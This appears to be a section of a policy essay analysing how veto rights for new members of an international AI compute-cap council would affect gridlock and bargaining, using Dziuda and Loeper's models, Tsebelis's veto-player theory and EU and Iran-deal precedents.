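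Something similar could happen with compute. Suppose a wave of cyberattacks leads all three council members to prefer a cap of 24 to the present 26 for the coming year. The newcomer values the safer year at 3 points, but it expects to want 26 again afterwards and to lose 1 point for each further year at 24. If it thinks one of the founders will refuse to restore the old cap for more than three years, it will vote against the cut, even though it wants the lower cap for the coming year.

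Dziuda and Loeper's basic model has two players and two policies, which we can call a strict cap and a loose cap. In each period, a player gains θ if the loose cap is in force and loses θ if the strict one is. The value of θ changes from period to period and can be negative, in which case the player prefers the strict cap. The cap changes only if both players vote to change it, and the resulting cap is the default in the next period.

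A player who thought only about the present would vote for the loose cap whenever θ was above zero. A player who looks ahead votes for it when θ is above a cutoff c:

c = (δ/2) × (V_strict − V_loose)

Here V_strict is the value of the player's future if the strict cap is the next default, and V_loose is its value if the loose cap is the next default. The weight the player gives the future is δ, between 0 and 1. A player who expects to need the loose cap later has a negative cutoff, so it votes for the loose cap even in some periods when the strict one would suit it better.

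In one of their numerical examples, the same random shock hits both players in each period. One player's θ averages 1 and the other's averages 0.01, so on average both prefer the loose cap, the second only slightly. With δ at 0.95, the first player's cutoff is −1.25 and the second's is 0.8. They vote differently in 77 percent of periods, although their real preferences differ in only 34 percent.

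The gap is that large because the fear reinforces itself. If each player expects the other to be stubborn, each expects the default to last longer, cares more about which default is chosen, and becomes more stubborn too. The effect is also sensitive to small differences. If the second player's average is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the cutoffs shrink to −0.19 and 0.09. By my arithmetic, the players then vote differently in about 38 percent of periods, while they really disagree in 30 percent. The published version, *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016), reports that even players with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock if they care enough about the future.

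The founders could therefore get stuck this way without any newcomer. Whether an extra veto makes it worse depends on whether the members' order from strictest to laxest ever changes. Dziuda and Loeper extend the model to any number of players and show that, if the order never changes, only two of them determine the outcome. Under unanimity, these are the strictest and the laxest. A newcomer that always stays between the founders would then have no effect, so the absorption rule would still hold even though every member considers the future when voting.

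The absorption rule fails if the newcomer might one day be the strictest or the laxest member. In an example from Dziuda and Loeper, two players have averages of 0.1 and −0.1. When the same shocks hit both, their cutoffs are 0.00036 away from zero. When each has its own shocks, so that their order can reverse, the cutoffs can be 3.2 away. If a newcomer's future position is hard to predict, all three members could start refusing cuts they now favour, even before the newcomer has disagreed with anybody.

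A newcomer that is already outside the core slows change more than Tsebelis's model predicts. It blocks changes it dislikes, and it also makes the other members defend their preferred default more stubbornly. Dziuda and Loeper (2018) find in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* that this strategic stubbornness grows as a body requires more consensus, and conclude that earlier work underestimated how much checks and balances slow change.

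The model behind these results has only two policies, so its players can't agree on a cap halfway between them, and they can't pay each other. A real council could do both, which should reduce the problem. It could also set an end date for each change. Dziuda and Loeper recommend such sunset clauses because they remove members' reason to fear being stuck with today's choice, but find the case for them less clear when circumstances keep alternating between two long-lasting conditions.

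The emergency procedure in the MIRI draft solves only part of the problem, because a cut has no end date once the council approves it. A newcomer that would accept a stricter cap for one year might refuse an open-ended one. If cuts expired unless the council renewed them each year, that objection would largely disappear, but every renewal would also give each veto holder another chance to ask for something in return.

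### Vetoes as bargaining chips

By March 2022, Iran and major powers had spent eleven months negotiating a return to the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and they seemed close to a deal. Russia, one of the parties, had just invaded Ukraine.

According to a timeline by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, demanded a written guarantee on 5 March that the new Western sanctions would not damage Russia's trade, investment or military cooperation with Iran. The American secretary of state called the demand irrelevant, and a French official called it blackmail. On 11 March, the EU's coordinator paused the talks because of "external factors", but said the final text was essentially ready. Four days later, Lavrov said Russia had received written guarantees.

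Axios' *Lavrov says Russia received "written guarantees" over Iran deal* (2022) suggests that Lavrov may have been backing down, since the guarantees he described covered only nuclear cooperation with Iran. If so, Russia held up the agreement for about ten days and got much less than it had asked for. But other disputes, mostly between Iran and the United States, then became the main obstacles, and the parties never concluded the agreement.

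It isn't certain that Russia caused the pause. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Ukraine Crisis Could Sideline Iran Nuclear Deal* reports that European negotiators blamed Russia, while Iranian officials blamed Washington's reluctance to lift its own sanctions. It adds that Iran might have gone ahead without Russia, in which case Russia's consent was less essential than it would be under a formal veto. Russia may also have come to like the deal less because it would have let more Iranian oil compete with Russia's. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a government is holding out for a concession or has changed its mind.

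The EU offers a clearer example. In September 2020, its foreign ministers wanted to impose sanctions on officials in Belarus after a disputed election. Cyprus withheld its consent because it wanted measures against Turkey, which was exploring for gas in waters that Cyprus claimed. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, calls the dispute with Turkey unrelated. On 2 October, the EU's leaders approved sanctions on about 40 Belarusian officials and promised to send Turkey a tough message, according to DW's *EU leaders agree Belarus sanctions* (2020). Cyprus delayed the decision by eleven days and got a statement instead of the measures it wanted.

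Hungary held out for longer and had more to bargain with. In December 2025, Orbán and the other EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic had secured an exemption from all interest and repayments. Then oil stopped flowing to Hungary through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine. Hungary accused Ukraine of cutting it off, and Ukraine blamed damage from Russian attacks.

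The loan needed three laws, one of which required unanimity. On 20 February 2026, Hungary refused to approve that law until the oil flowed again, according to Banker's *Унгария блокира заема от 90 млрд. евро на ЕС за Украйна* (2026), a Bulgarian report. Ukraine allowed the pipeline to reopen to end the veto, according to LiFO's *Βίκτορ Όρμπαν: Αποσύρει το βέτο στην Ουκρανία*, a Greek report that draws on the German news agency. Associated Press' *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026) dates the EU's final approval to 23 April.

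Hungary had already accepted the loan in December, which suggests that the loan was tolerable to it. It still stopped the loan for two months, twice as long as an emergency cut would last under the MIRI draft. The oil may not have been Orbán's only motive, since he was facing an election in April and Banker suggests that he was trying to exploit hostility to Ukraine.

Tsebelis's model does not account for issue linkage, because a government that links issues rejects the option closer to its ideal point in the hope of getting a third option.

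Adding the other issue to the drawing alone doesn't solve this. Suppose the cap is 29 and the founders propose 25, which is what the newcomer wants, but the newcomer also wants chip sales of 3 and both founders want 0. Written as (cap, chip sales), the newcomer's ideal point is (25, 3). It is 5 steps from the present rule, (29, 0), and only 3 from the proposal, (25, 0), so in Tsebelis's model the newcomer still votes yes. If it bargains instead, it can refuse and ask for chips as well.

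The founders might well accept the newcomer's demand. The United States, at (26, 0), is 3 steps from the present rule, so it would prefer a cap of 25 with chip sales of up to about 2.8 to keeping the cap at 29. China would accept even more chip sales. If the founders believed the threat, the newcomer could get nearly all the chips it wanted, even though it agreed with them about the cap.

The more the founders need a change, the more a newcomer can demand for agreeing to it. If the present cap were 27, the United States would find 25 no better and would offer nothing for the cut. The founders' bargaining position would be weakest in an emergency that made both of them desperate for a cut.

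The other veto holders' main defence against a newcomer that shares their aims is still to doubt its threats. Hungary's threat was believable partly because it had little to lose by blocking the loan. An AI council should worry most about members that have few large computers and little fear of AI accidents, but badly want something else. On present evidence, Russia fits that description better than the EU does.

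Founders can link issues too, as China did over chip sales in the 2024 Geneva talks. Two vetoes already allow a good deal of linkage, so a third adds to a problem the agency would have anyway.

### What a harmless veto is worth

Leaving a state out can also be risky. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to dangerous AI development must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The founders might accept an occasional blocked change if a usually redundant veto persuaded such a state to join.

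But states could also be induced to join without a veto. According to the same paper, a coalition led by the two powers could bring in nearly every other state with security, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, economic sanctions. The case for giving a veto is therefore strongest for the few states that can resist such pressure. Russia has lived with heavy sanctions since 2022, and the EU and India are large enough that sanctions on them would also hurt the founders.

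Such governments may care about status as much as control, as India's milder tone on nuclear rules after 2008 suggests. A government with a veto would also find it harder to tell its citizens that foreigners had imposed a rule on them. That could help in Russia, where officials present foreign control of technology as a threat.

A veto also insures a new member against later rule changes. The member can accept a cap today because it knows the founders can't later rewrite the rules against it. The founders give up little if they never want to do so. But the insurance is valuable only because they might, so founders who expect the veto never to block anything they want are probably offering the new member less than it thinks it is getting.

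Under the MIRI draft, council members pay the coalition's regular budget, so new members would share this cost. They would also gain a veto over the budget and over challenge inspections, which are inspections of suspected violations, because the council approves both by consensus. Even if the founders absorbed a newcomer's views on the compute cap, the newcomer could still hold up the agency's money.

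Blocking a change to the cap only leaves the old cap in force, while blocking a budget could leave the agency without money. So a government looking for a concession would do better to threaten to block a budget or an inspection than to argue about the cap. The founders could reduce this risk by limiting a newcomer's veto to changes in the rules, and by letting last year's budget continue when the council can't agree on a new one.

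### Safer kinds of seat

The safest kind of seat is the consultative one that the MIRI draft already allows, which lets a member speak in debates but not vote. A consultative member can't block a change, however far its position moves and whatever else it wants. It can still warn the founders about a problem or help word a rule.

The drawback is that such a seat offers no protection, because the founders choose whom to invite and could stop inviting a government that annoyed them. Russia might consider a meeting where it could speak but not vote only slightly better than the closed meetings it objects to.

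A veto that expires offers more protection. The founders could grant it for five years and renew it only if both agreed. If a newcomer drifted out of the core or used its veto to extract favours, they could let it lapse. But they might have to wait for the term to end, and an accident equally likely at any time in those five years would come, on average, two and a half years before then. A member that expected to lose its veto would also have good reason to use it while it could. And because either founder could refuse renewal, Washington might threaten to end Russia's veto, or Beijing to end India's, for reasons unconnected with AI.

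The opposite arrangement, in which a member gets its seat first and its veto later, has been proposed before. In 2005, Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed that they and two African states become permanent members of the Security Council but not use a veto until a review fifteen years later. The proposal never came to a vote, but it suggests that India, at least, values a permanent seat enough to take one without an immediate veto. On an AI council, such a delay would let the founders see how a newcomer behaved before deciding whether to trust it with a veto.

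A third design would require two of the three newcomers to act together to veto a change. Each founder would keep its own veto, so a change would pass if both founders and at least two newcomers accepted it. The table compares this design with separate vetoes, again with the United States at 26 and China at 24.

| Newcomers' ideal caps | How they can block | Room if the cap is now 29 | Room if the cap is now 27 | Room if the cap is now 23 |
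|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, 25 and 28 | Each alone | 27 to 29 | None | None |
| 22, 25 and 28 | Two together | 23 to 29 | 25 to 27 | 23 to 25 |
| 25, 27 and 28 | Each alone | 27 to 29 | None | 23 to 25 |
| 25, 27 and 28 | Two together | 25 to 29 | None | 23 to 25 |

When the two outliers disagree with each other, the two-vote block gives the founders back all the room they would have had alone. It helps less when both are lax. The founders can then lower a cap of 29 to 25 instead of 27, but they still can't move from a cap of 27.

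This design also makes linkage harder, because the founders can ignore a single government that holds out for a concession. Under it, Cyprus would have needed a partner with its own reason to delay the sanctions on Belarus. Two governments could still agree to help each other, but the founders would need to win over only one of them.

One member that objected to everything would weaken the arrangement. Tsebelis makes a similar point about parliaments. If one of six equal parties always votes no, a bill that needs the support of four parties must win four of the remaining five. On the AI council, if Russia opposed every proposal, the EU and India would each have a veto in practice, because either could supply the second vote needed to block one.

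The two-vote block wouldn't help much either if the founders moved and all the newcomers stayed behind. In the accident example, three newcomers at 25 would together refuse every cut, just as one did with a veto of its own. The founders could make the block temporary, so that two newcomers could, for example, delay a cut for ninety days but not stop it. The newcomers would then have time to examine the evidence and ask for changes, but they would lose the assurance that nobody could overrule them, which may be what they wanted most from a veto.
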